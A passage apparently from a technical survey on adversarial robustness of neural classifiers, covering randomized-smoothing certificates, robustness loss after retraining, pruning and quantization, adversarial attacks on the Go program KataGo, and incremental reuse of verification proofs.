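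The attack-tested figure is an upper bound, but a better attack would have to break nearly half of the surviving images to lower it to the certified record. Better attacks on leading adversarially trained models have usually lowered their scores by only two or three points. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is therefore probably much more robust than any certified one, although nobody can prove it.

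### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes certification easier by changing the model. Take any classifier $f$ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of an input $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever class $f$ gives most often over these noisy copies. If $f$ gives the top class with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of

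$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

Moving $x$ by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The top class loses the most probability when its region has a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. Its probability then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, it falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 1.16. For a region of any other shape, the probability falls no further for the same move, so the top class keeps its majority up to a distance of 1.16.

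In the section on geometry, the same formula gave the distance to the nearest error for linear models. For an ordinary network, a noise test guaranteed nothing about the clean image, because rare errors could lie anywhere around it. Those errors may still exist in $f$, but they can change $g$'s answer only if they occur on a majority of the noisy copies. Random sampling can certify $g$ because $g$'s answer depends on a probability, which sampling estimates well.

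*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* follows a typical procedure on CIFAR-10:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Run $f$ on 10,000 new copies and count how often it gives that class.
3. Compute a lower limit for the class's true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high.
4. If the limit is at least one half, put it into the formula for $R$. Otherwise, give no answer.

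For a lower limit of 0.99, about 9,930 of the 10,000 copies have to agree. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the limit is only $0.001^{1/n}$, so the number of samples sets a maximum radius:

| Noisy copies per image | Highest possible lower limit on $p$ | Largest radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

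Each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 0.3 to the radius. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an L2 length of up to 1.74, so 10,000 samples at this noise level can't certify that budget for any image. More noise would increase the maximum radius, but $\sigma = 0.5$ is already half the full range of a pixel value, and $f$ has to recognise the object through the noise.

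Smoothing works with a network of any design because it only needs to run the network, but it must run it many times. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set with the procedure above takes 101 million runs. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that papers on smoothing typically certify only 1% of the ImageNet validation images to save time. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster version on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

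The certificates are also probabilistic. With a 0.1% risk for each image, up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, one perturbation set and one exact model. A proof for a photograph of a cat with a perturbation budget of 8/255 gives no guarantee for another photograph, a budget of 9/255 or a small rotation. It also gives no guarantee for a retrained model, and rounding errors can make the deployed program differ from the network in the proof.

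A certificate normally shows only that the model's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the model also classifies correctly. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is, on average over the data distribution, a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget. They assume that no allowed perturbation changes the true label, but human tests of Bartoldson and colleagues' model showed that some perturbations do at 8/255.

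Certified accuracy is still an average over sampled test inputs. For the network with 35.49% certified accuracy on 10,000 images, the margin of error is about one percentage point at 95% confidence. Certified accuracy estimates what share of new images of the same kind the verifier could certify, but it doesn't identify which ones.

An operator can run the verifier on every input that arrives and reject those it can't certify. This works even if an attacker has already altered the input. If the model gives the same answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the altered input, and the original is also within $\varepsilon$ of it, the model would have given the original that same answer. An attacker can still cause a rejection unless the verifier can certify every altered version, which requires the model to give the same answer everywhere within $2\varepsilon$ of the original.

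Checks of this kind have to be fast. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 contest results in which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small residual network. Interval and Lipschitz bounds are much quicker but work well only on networks trained for them. Mangal and colleagues therefore argue that certification is useful mainly when it is part of training.

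### Are norm-bounded certificates worth having?

Mangal and colleagues wrote their paper because certified defences were not in wide use and critics doubted the whole approach. A common criticism is that the threat model is both too weak and too strong. Real attackers don't keep their changes within 8/255, so a certificate may not cover what they do. But many attackers can't control every pixel separately, so making a model resist attacks that nobody could carry out may reduce its accuracy.

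Like Carlini and colleagues in the first section, they reply that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical system. A norm limit is crude but precise enough for a proof, and they doubt that anyone could formally define all the changes that preserve an image's meaning. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

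The same methods extend to some more realistic changes. A verifier can treat the angle of a rotation as the input and certify a range of angles. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movements more crudely, by letting each pixel vary between its lowest and highest values during the movement. The movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that certificates end the cycle of defences and new attacks described in the previous section. For example, one faulty line in an attack could not have led Sabre's designers to report a certified accuracy of 89%. A bug in a verifier could cause a similar mistake, but the contest shows that such mistakes are rare with the best verifiers.

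The loss of accuracy is harder to answer. Mangal and colleagues point out that if the classes are far enough apart, some Lipschitz-bounded function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. But training may not find that function, as with Pal and colleagues' theorem, and the 8/255 networks in the table above misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images. For ordinary image recognition, a model tested against attacks is currently a better choice, even without a guarantee.

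The case for certificates is much stronger when a few inputs describe the real hazard. The collision-avoidance networks take five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and engineers can state which advice would be wrong over whole ranges of these values. These ranges describe the situations in which the system has to work, whereas the norm-bounded set around a test image is only a proxy for what an attacker might do.

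## What happens to robustness when a model is retrained or slightly changed?

The three-input classifier from earlier sections outputs "yes" if the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 1$ is positive. At (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the classifier is provably robust to changes of up to $\varepsilon = 0.03$ per value, because the score stays positive even under the worst such change, which lowers it by 0.03 × 6 = 0.18, from 0.2 to 0.02.

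If an update changes the weight 3 to 2.9, the score at the same input falls to 0.17. The answer is still correct, so a test on the unaltered input would show no problem. But the worst change now lowers the score by 0.03 × 5.9 = 0.177, to −0.007, so the attacker can evade the classifier. The old proof is still correct for the original model, but it does not apply to the updated one.

### More robust on average, newly vulnerable on some inputs

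In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measured how often replacing an image classifier loses robustness on individual images. They call a test image a robustness negative flip if an attack finds an adversarial example for it against the new model but not against the old one. They generated new attacks against each of seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using 2,000 test images and 50 steps of APGD with a budget of 8/255. They compared every pair of models as if one had replaced the other. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips.

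The highest rate among these came from replacing the model they call M3 with M5. The share of images that the attack could get misclassified fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images. The individual changes were much larger:

| | No adversarial example found on M5 | Adversarial example found on M5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial example found on M3 | 1,043 | 126 | 1,169 |
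| Adversarial example found on M3 | 144 | 687 | 831 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

The update made 144 images safe and 126 others vulnerable. A bigger average gain didn't prevent new vulnerabilities. Replacing M1 with M7, the most robust of the seven models, cut the number of vulnerable images by 149 but made 65 previously safe images vulnerable.

The two models share most of their weaknesses. If M5's failures were independent of M3's, we would expect about 475 flips instead of 126. So the old results are informative about the new model, but we can't use them to identify which of the 1,169 apparently safe images have become unsafe.

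The 2% to 6% range has two limitations. The seven models come from different research groups and differ in design and training, so the experiment measures the effect of replacing one published model with another. Retraining a single model might cause more flips or fewer. The attack can also miss adversarial examples, so some of the 126 images may have been vulnerable on M3 all along. Attacking one model twice from different random starting points would show how many apparent flips come from the attack itself.

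Angioni and colleagues also tried to prevent the flips. They trained the new model further on adversarial examples, penalizing it for departing from the old model's outputs wherever the old model had resisted attack. They proved that such a penalty does not slow a model's improvement with more data. The method helped only modestly. Over ten updates, the average rate of robustness negative flips fell from 4.93% to 4.75%. For the update from M3 to M5, the number of flipped images fell from 126 to 120.

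### Further training can remove robustness

A much more harmful kind of update in the same experiments used a fine-tuning method that Yan and colleagues had developed to stop updates from introducing new mistakes on ordinary images. The method trains the new model on unaltered images and pulls its outputs towards the old model's, especially where the old model was right. Angioni and colleagues applied it to M5 four times, each time with a different old model. Each run made only twelve passes over 40,000 training images.

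| Version of M5 | Held-out accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 87.11% | 59.35% |
| Fine-tuned to resemble M1 | 91.99% | 44.30% |
| Fine-tuned to resemble M3 | 93.23% | 33.90% |
| Fine-tuned to resemble M4 | 93.84% | 27.05% |
| Fine-tuned to resemble M2 | 94.65% | 15.95% |

The order of these five versions by held-out accuracy is the exact reverse of their order by robust accuracy. A team that checked only held-out accuracy would have released the last version, which had lost almost three quarters of its robust accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the starting model, though. The same method lowered M7's robust accuracy only from 63.3% to between 57% and 59%.

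On the concentric spheres, further training made even the quadratic network that started out perfect vulnerable to attack. The network was initially at least 99.8% confident in the right answer on both spheres. When Gilmer and colleagues continued ordinary training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 training steps the attack could find adversarial examples.

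This happens because cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing confidence at typical points even after every answer is correct. Meanwhile, individual coefficients can drift out of range.

### Retrained Go programs

The longest public record of attack, retraining and renewed attack comes from the board game Go. The attacker is limited by the rules of the game rather than by a perturbation budget, and chooses moves that lead to positions the program misjudges.

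KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network and searches through possible continuations, with the number of "visits" measuring how much it searches before each move. Researchers had trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The adversary is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

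In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of removing this weakness. For each defended program, they trained new adversaries through many games against a frozen copy of it. The adversaries could run the program's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the ring pattern. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using any search. But after further training against that network, the adversary won 47% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits. More search normally helps the defender, so the comparison probably understates how much the extra training helped the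 attacker. Later versions of KataGo, with over twice as much of this defensive training, also lost to new adversaries.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the program trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against the program. In each round, the program learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary used to train it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns, with a vision transformer trained from scratch. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

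All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The last column gives the total compute used to train each adversary, including the model it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (another adversary) | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
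| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 512 visits, so the attack with an 81% win rate did defeat a superhuman program. But eight times as much search cut that rate to 4%, and the 91% attack also weakened with more search, so the defences did make reliable attacks harder. The transformer's 467% compute figure is high because the program had received little training and its adversary inherited most of its compute from the original adversary. The additional training for this attack took less compute than training the transformer.

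The nine rounds also weakened the program's ordinary play. The undefended 2022 version beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

All but one of the attacks in the table were new variants of the ring. To a human, these variants look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer argued that the number of different ring positions is combinatorially large, because rings vary in size, for example, and in whether the stones inside them are alive. Rings are rare in the games that KataGo plays against itself, so it learns them badly. An adversary finds and exploits only one or two of the resulting flaws, so training against it repairs those and leaves many others undiscovered.

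A later network design looks more promising, but nobody has trained a new adversary against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it against the original adversary by replaying 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The adversary won 70.44% of the 720 games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The paper does not report a visit count for these games. The original adversary did even worse against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, but that transformer then lost to a new adversary.

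The KataGo project announced stronger networks on its training site in March and April 2026. The site's update log lists no adversarial tests of these networks, and the win rates above are for earlier ones.

### Pruning and quantization

Engineers often change a finished model to make it smaller or faster. Pruning deletes weights, usually those closest to zero. In the three-input classifier, it would delete the weight −1 and leave the score $2x_1 + 3x_3 - 1$. At the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the worst-case score for $\varepsilon = 0.03$ rises from 0.02 to 0.55, so this input becomes much safer.

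The input (0.25, 0.2, 0.15) fares worse. Its correct answer is "no", and its score before pruning is −0.25, which an attacker can raise only to −0.07. After pruning, the score is −0.05, which still gives the right answer, but an attacker can raise it to 0.10 and change the answer to "yes".

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. It changes every weight slightly, and its measured effect on robustness varies from model to model.

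*AERIAL* (2026) found that reducing precision from 32 to 8 bits had almost no average effect on the robustness of networks that classify recordings of brain activity. A direct attack left one network with 22.83% accuracy at 32 bits, and left two simulated 8-bit versions with 22.57% and 22.52%. The researchers also compared simulated and real 8-bit arithmetic. The robust accuracies were 27.58% and 27.78%, but the two gave different answers on 2.16% of the attacked inputs.

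Other models seem to become more robust when quantized. *GenoArmory* (2025) reports that quantization made attacks much less successful on one family of DNA-sequence models but barely changed their success on another. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), the success rate of an adversarial patch (a conspicuous printed pattern placed in the picture) fell from 91.8% to 62.1% when an image transformer was quantized from 32 to 8 bits.

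Such a drop may not be a gain in robustness. Rounding can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, as it did in the rounded version of the three-input classifier. *AERIAL* checked for this by creating attacks on the 32-bit network and replaying them on the 8-bit versions. The replayed attacks worked nearly as well as direct attacks, so rounding was not hiding adversarial examples there. A team that sees a quantized model resist an attack can run the same check.

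### The same weights on different hardware

A model's outputs can change even if its weights stay the same. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the answer depends on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$, but it gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this sum into a digit classifier as a hidden switch. With the same weights, one version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version responded to the order of additions. On a graphics processor, it had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

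They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks, including three of β-CROWN, which the winner of the VNN-COMP contest builds on. Since each network misclassifies nearly everything in some environment, a verifier that covered all environments should have certified no image. All ten set-ups missed the precision switch and the hardest order switch. Most of these tools account for rounding in their own calculations, but they prove facts about the network in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds cover the deployed program if the verifier follows the program's exact precision, rounding and order of operations. They also prove that the guarantee can fail when that order is unknown or varies from run to run.

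An attacker designed these networks to fail, so they don't show how often rounding breaks certificates for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how often this happens with a certifier whose program is itself formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers run at 32 bits, the search found false certificates only for perturbations with an L2 length of about two millionths or less, and none at the budgets people use, between 0.141 and 0.3. Lower precision makes the problem larger, and at 16 bits false certificates appeared at budgets of up to 0.009.

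Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, the huge intermediate values caused large rounding errors. Held-out accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of the certified images. On similarly altered models, he refuted 204 certificates for clothing pictures and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued for CIFAR-10.

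Rounding is a minor worry for a network that its owner trained and runs at 32 bits, but it matters much more for weights from an untrusted source. Murray's own certifier adds an upper bound on the total rounding error, rejects every certificate he had refuted, and still takes only milliseconds per image.

### Why old adversarial examples often still work

The easiest test of an updated model is to replay the adversarial examples that fooled the old one. Many of them usually work again. In the three-input classifier, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. Changing a weight from 3 to 2.9 changes none of the signs, so the same perturbation is still the worst. Quantization has much the same effect on a large network. In *AERIAL*, the gradients of the 32-bit network and an 8-bit version pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

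Adversarial examples can also survive a change of architecture, since separately trained networks often rely on the same fragile features. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, an older ImageNet classifier, and ran them on other models:

| Model | Fooled by an older attack | Fooled by a newer attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
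| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 91.7% | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 82.0% | 95.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 49.5% | 75.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 45.1% | 71.3% |

The less a new model resembles the old one, the fewer adversarial examples carry over. Suppose a company replaces ResNet-50 with ViT and retests it on the images it saved from the older attack. About half of them no longer work, but this doesn't show that ViT is robust, because the newer attack fools it with 75.5% of its images, still without using ViT's gradients.

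Even a model that is exactly as vulnerable as its predecessor can pass a replay test. Suppose retraining turns the three-input classifier into

$$s(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1.6.$$

The score at (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) is still 0.2. With a budget of 0.05, the adversarial example that evaded the old classifier was (0.35, 0.55, 0.25). The new classifier gives it a score of 0.1 and correctly classifies it as "yes". But the signs of the second and third weights have changed, so the attacker should now move those values the other way. The input (0.35, 0.45, 0.35) is within the same budget and evades the new classifier with a score of −0.1. The smallest budget that allows evasion is still 0.2/6, or about 0.033.

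A retrained network can classify some old adversarial images correctly. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) trained six networks of each of three designs, used five of each to make adversarial images, and tested the sixth on those images. The VGG network tested classified 0.01% of them correctly. The two ResNets tested classified 26% to 27% correctly, although they had no defence. The paper warns that when a model changes, its adversarial examples may be shifted slightly from the old ones.

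Rerunning the old attack from scratch on the new model is a better test than replaying its earlier results, but the attack's old settings may not suit the new model. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran one attack with 432 different settings against six defences for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. The strongest 5% of settings against each defence overlapped little with those against the others, so an attack tuned for one defence was often a poor choice against another.

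## How much of an earlier search or proof can be reused on the changed model?

After testing a model, an evaluator may have adversarial examples for some inputs, proofs of robustness for others, and only a record of failed attacks for the rest. These results all describe the old model, and they differ widely in how much work they save on the updated one.

### Adversarial examples and failed searches

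Replaying an old adversarial example takes one run of the new model. In Angioni and colleagues' experiment, the attack found adversarial examples for 831 of 2,000 images on the old model, M3. Running the new model, M5, on all 831 would take less than a tenth of the computation AutoAttack uses on a single image when it fails to find an adversarial example. If 500 of the 831 still caused errors, M5's robust accuracy on the 2,000 images could be at most 75%, and a team that required 80% could reject the update at once.

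A stored set of past failures, which software engineers call a regression suite, can justify rejecting an update but not approving one, since the new model may have other adversarial examples. The suite becomes less informative if the team trains on it, as happened with KataGo and its original adversary.

An adversarial example that no longer causes an error can still serve as a starting point for a new search, though not always a good one. When retraining changed the three-input classifier's score to $4x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1.6$, the old adversarial example (0.35, 0.55, 0.25) stopped working. With steps of 0.02, PGD needs three steps to reach an error from that point but only two from the original input, because two of the old example's values first have to move back toward their original values. An evaluator should therefore use old examples in addition to the usual starting points.

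The result of a failed search cannot by itself be reused on the changed model. It shows only that the old model correctly classified the points the attack tried, which the attack found by following the old model's gradients. The evaluator can reuse the attack's code and perhaps its settings, but has to run it again on all 1,169 images for which it found no adversarial example on M3.

### Reusing the cases in a proof

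*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) raised the problem of proofs becoming outdated as developers of self-driving cars keep fine-tuning the networks that interpret camera images. Repeating the whole proof after each round of fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for parts of the old proof that can be reused.

A branch-and-bound proof splits the problem into cases by which ReLUs are on or off. New weights invalidate the bounds for each case, but the old cases still cover every possibility because every ReLU in the updated network is still either on or off. If the verifier can prove each case again with the new weights, the proof is complete.

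*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a verifier called IVAN. IVAN stores the old proof as a tree. The root is the whole problem, each split creates two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier proved without splitting further.

Their toy example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs. The verifier must prove that the output plus 14 is never negative. Its first lower bound on that sum is −7, so it starts splitting. Four splits produce a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves, and the verifier computes a bound at each node, for nine bounding steps in total. For a slightly changed network, starting from scratch takes nine steps again, whereas starting from the five old leaves takes five steps and no new splits.

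IVAN also removes splits that helped little. It measures a split by how much it raised the lower bound $B$ over that of the undivided case, using the branch that improved less:

$$\min\big(B_{\text{on}} - B_{\text{before}},\; B_{\text{off}} - B_{\text{before}}\big).$$

If this number is below a chosen threshold, IVAN deletes the split and keeps only the branch whose bound changed less. In the toy example, the first split was of little use, and removing it leaves a tree with three leaves. The verifier then proves the changed network safe in three bounding steps. If a leaf of the pruned tree were too hard to prove, IVAN would split it further, prioritizing ReLUs that had been useful in the old proof. Pruning can therefore slow verification without producing a false proof.

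### How large a change can the old tree survive?

Ugare and colleagues proved a limit for updates that change only the last layer's weights. Let $E$ be the matrix of changes, and $\|E\|_F$ the square root of the sum of their squares. Let $m$ be the smallest lower bound at any leaf of the old proof, $c$ the vector of coefficients that combines the network's outputs into the quantity being bounded, and $\eta$ the greatest length that the last hidden layer's vector of values can have according to the verifier's bounds. The old tree proves the updated network safe without further splitting if

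$$\|E\|_F \le \frac{m}{\|c\|_2\,\eta}.$$

The update can lower the bounded quantity by at most $\|c\|_2\,\|E\|_F\,\eta$, and the condition ensures that the old proof's margin covers this drop. The three-input classifier has only one layer, so its inputs take the place of the hidden values. At (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) with a budget of 0.03, its worst score was 0.02. The longest allowed input is (0.43, 0.53, 0.33), with length 0.76, and $\|c\|_2$ is 1. The limit on $\|E\|_F$ is therefore 0.02/0.76, or about 0.026. Changing the weight 3 to 2.98 stays within the limit, so the old proof remains valid. Changing it to 2.9 exceeds the limit, and that update did make the input vulnerable.

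The theorem covers reuse of the unpruned tree. It doesn't apply when an update changes earlier layers, as quantization and retraining usually do, so the evidence for those changes is experimental. By geometric mean, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a verifier starting from scratch on quantized image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The speedup depended heavily on the size of the change. In the table, a number below 1 means IVAN was slower than starting from scratch.

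| Image classifier | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random changes of 2% | Random changes of 5% | Random changes of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
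| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

When every weight changed by 10%, the old tree led the verifier to split on the wrong ReLUs, and IVAN was slower on four of the five networks. Full retraining can change weights much more, so these results support reuse only after quantization or light fine-tuning.

Most of the time saved came from a few hard problems. On one of them, pruning the old 345-node tree left 14 leaves to check, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy problems took slightly longer than before because storing and processing the tree takes time.

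The networks had fewer than 10,000 ReLUs, and the baseline verifier solved linear programs on CPUs. Having fewer cases might save less time for α,β-CROWN, because it handles many at once on a GPU.

IVAN also has no specific method for finding a counterexample quickly if the update has made the network unsafe. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later tool, Olive, that first checks the cases in which the old network came closest to failing. Olive clearly outperformed IVAN on problems that had a counterexample and matched it on those that ended in a proof.

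### Reusing contradictions

A verifier can also store the conditions that ruled out an error. Suppose it proves that no allowed input can cause an error while ReLU A is off, B is off and C is on. Often the proof doesn't need all three conditions. If A being off is enough to rule out an error, the verifier can skip every other case in which A is off.

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses these minimal contradictions on compressed networks. Since compression changes the weights, the solver first checks whether each contradiction still holds. If it does, the solver skips every case it rules out. If the old network had a counterexample instead of a proof, the solver starts with the case that contained it and works outwards to the nearest unchecked cases.

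On quantized collision-avoidance networks, at least 90% of the contradictions in each stored proof still held, and verification was 14.1 times as fast on average. On small digit classifiers with 20% of their connections removed, it was 9.2 times as fast on average, but in about a sixth of the proofs, no more than 20% of the contradictions still held. On three problems, the method was much slower than starting from scratch.

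These speedups look better than IVAN's, but Li and Li measured them against a basic solver they had written themselves, and the digit classifiers had at most 200 hidden units. The method's real advantage over IVAN is that it can handle networks that have lost units or connections.

Contradictions are easier to reuse when the network stays the same and only the question changes. For example, an evaluator looking for the largest safe budget around an image might test 0.04 and then 0.03. Every input allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so a contradiction found at 0.04 still holds at 0.03 without rechecking, though it may not hold at 0.05. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved that this reuse is safe whenever the new question is a narrower version of the old one, and measured speedups of up to 1.9 times. Their proof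 requires the same network, so it doesn't justify reusing contradictions on an updated model without checking them.

### Proof templates

Incomplete verifiers, which often carry ranges of values through a network without splitting it into cases, can save work by stopping partway. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) gives an example in which $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.1 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.4. The first layer computes $5x_1 + 5x_2$ and $5x_1 - 5x_2$ and applies a ReLU to each, so the first unit's output lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second's is always 0.

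Suppose the verifier has already proved that the later layers give the right answer whenever the first unit is between 1 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 0.5. This region is a proof template. The ranges above fit inside it, so the verifier can certify the input set without computing the remaining layers.

Researchers first used templates for many related checks on one network. For example, a 2 × 2-pixel sticker can go in 729 places on an MNIST digit. A verifier treats each place as a separate check, but one template may be enough for many of them.

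On a changed network, the verifier must also check that the template is still valid for the new later layers. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic's tool, FANC, adjusts the old templates to the new network, which takes much less time than building new ones. It then computes the ranges that the new network's early layers produce and checks whether they fit the templates. If an update changes the first weight in the example from 5 to 4, the first unit's range becomes 1.5 to 2.4, which still fits. FANC's median speedup over running the same verifier from scratch was 1.55x on quantized networks and 1.48x on pruned ones.

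*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) tests how far templates can help with new questions about an unchanged network, and explains the limits in terms of stable ReLUs. A ReLU is stable for a set of inputs if it is on for all of them or off for all of them. Unstable ReLUs loosen the verifier's bounds.

A template must treat a unit as unstable if it is unstable in any question the template covers. If a template covers 20 questions, each with five unstable units that are stable in all the others, it has at least 100 unstable units, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Reuse therefore works only if mostly the same units stay stable across the questions. Even that isn't always enough, because in some CIFAR-10 networks most units in the early layers were stable across questions, but their ranges differed too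 much to fit inside one template.

The possible saving also depends on where the template is. In a seven-layer network, a template after the second layer that covers 80% of the questions saves at most 0.8 × 5/7, or 57%, of the work. If it covers none, building and checking it only adds time. With the earlier method, which always put templates at the same two layers, verification took up to 14% longer in such cases.

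Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions per image before deciding whether to use templates and where to put them. In their tests, an attacker could change any three pixels of an image, which produced 75,000 questions per image. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method. On its best network, it was 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates.

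### Reusing noisy samples

Randomized smoothing needs a different kind of reuse because its certificates come from counting a model's answers on noisy copies of an image. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, run the updated model on some of the same noisy copies and count how often it disagrees with the old one. If the old model gave the top class with probability at least $p$, and the two models disagree with probability at most $\zeta$, the new model gives that class with probability at least $p - \zeta$. The new certified radius is

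$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta),$$

as long as $p - \zeta$ is above one half.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, so the old radius is 0.64. If the models agree on all 1,000 copies, $\zeta$ is at most 0.0069, with a 0.1% risk of error, and the new radius is 0.62. Certifying the new model from scratch with 1,000 copies would give a radius of only about 0.56 if the model assigned 90% of them to the top class. Comparing the models works better because a rate near zero takes fewer samples to estimate precisely than a rate near 0.5. For the same reason, the comparison has no advantage when $p$ is already close to 1, so the method then uses the standard procedure.

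For a CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, the method cut certification time for 500 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a speedup of 4.1. On ImageNet, the speedups for 8-bit weights were only 1.24 and 1.33 at the two certified radii compared. With 20% of an ImageNet network's weights removed, the original and pruned networks disagreed more often, and the method was slower than starting over at two of three noise levels, with a speedup of 0.87.

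The formula requires only that the two models give similar answers on noisy images, not that they have similar weights, so it would also be valid for a retrained model. But the risks of error add up, so a 0.1% risk in the old certificate and another 0.1% in the comparison give the new certificate a risk of up to 0.2%. An evaluator who certified each update from the previous one would add another risk and another $\zeta$ every time. Comparing every update directly with the original model avoids this build-up.

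### What rules require after a change

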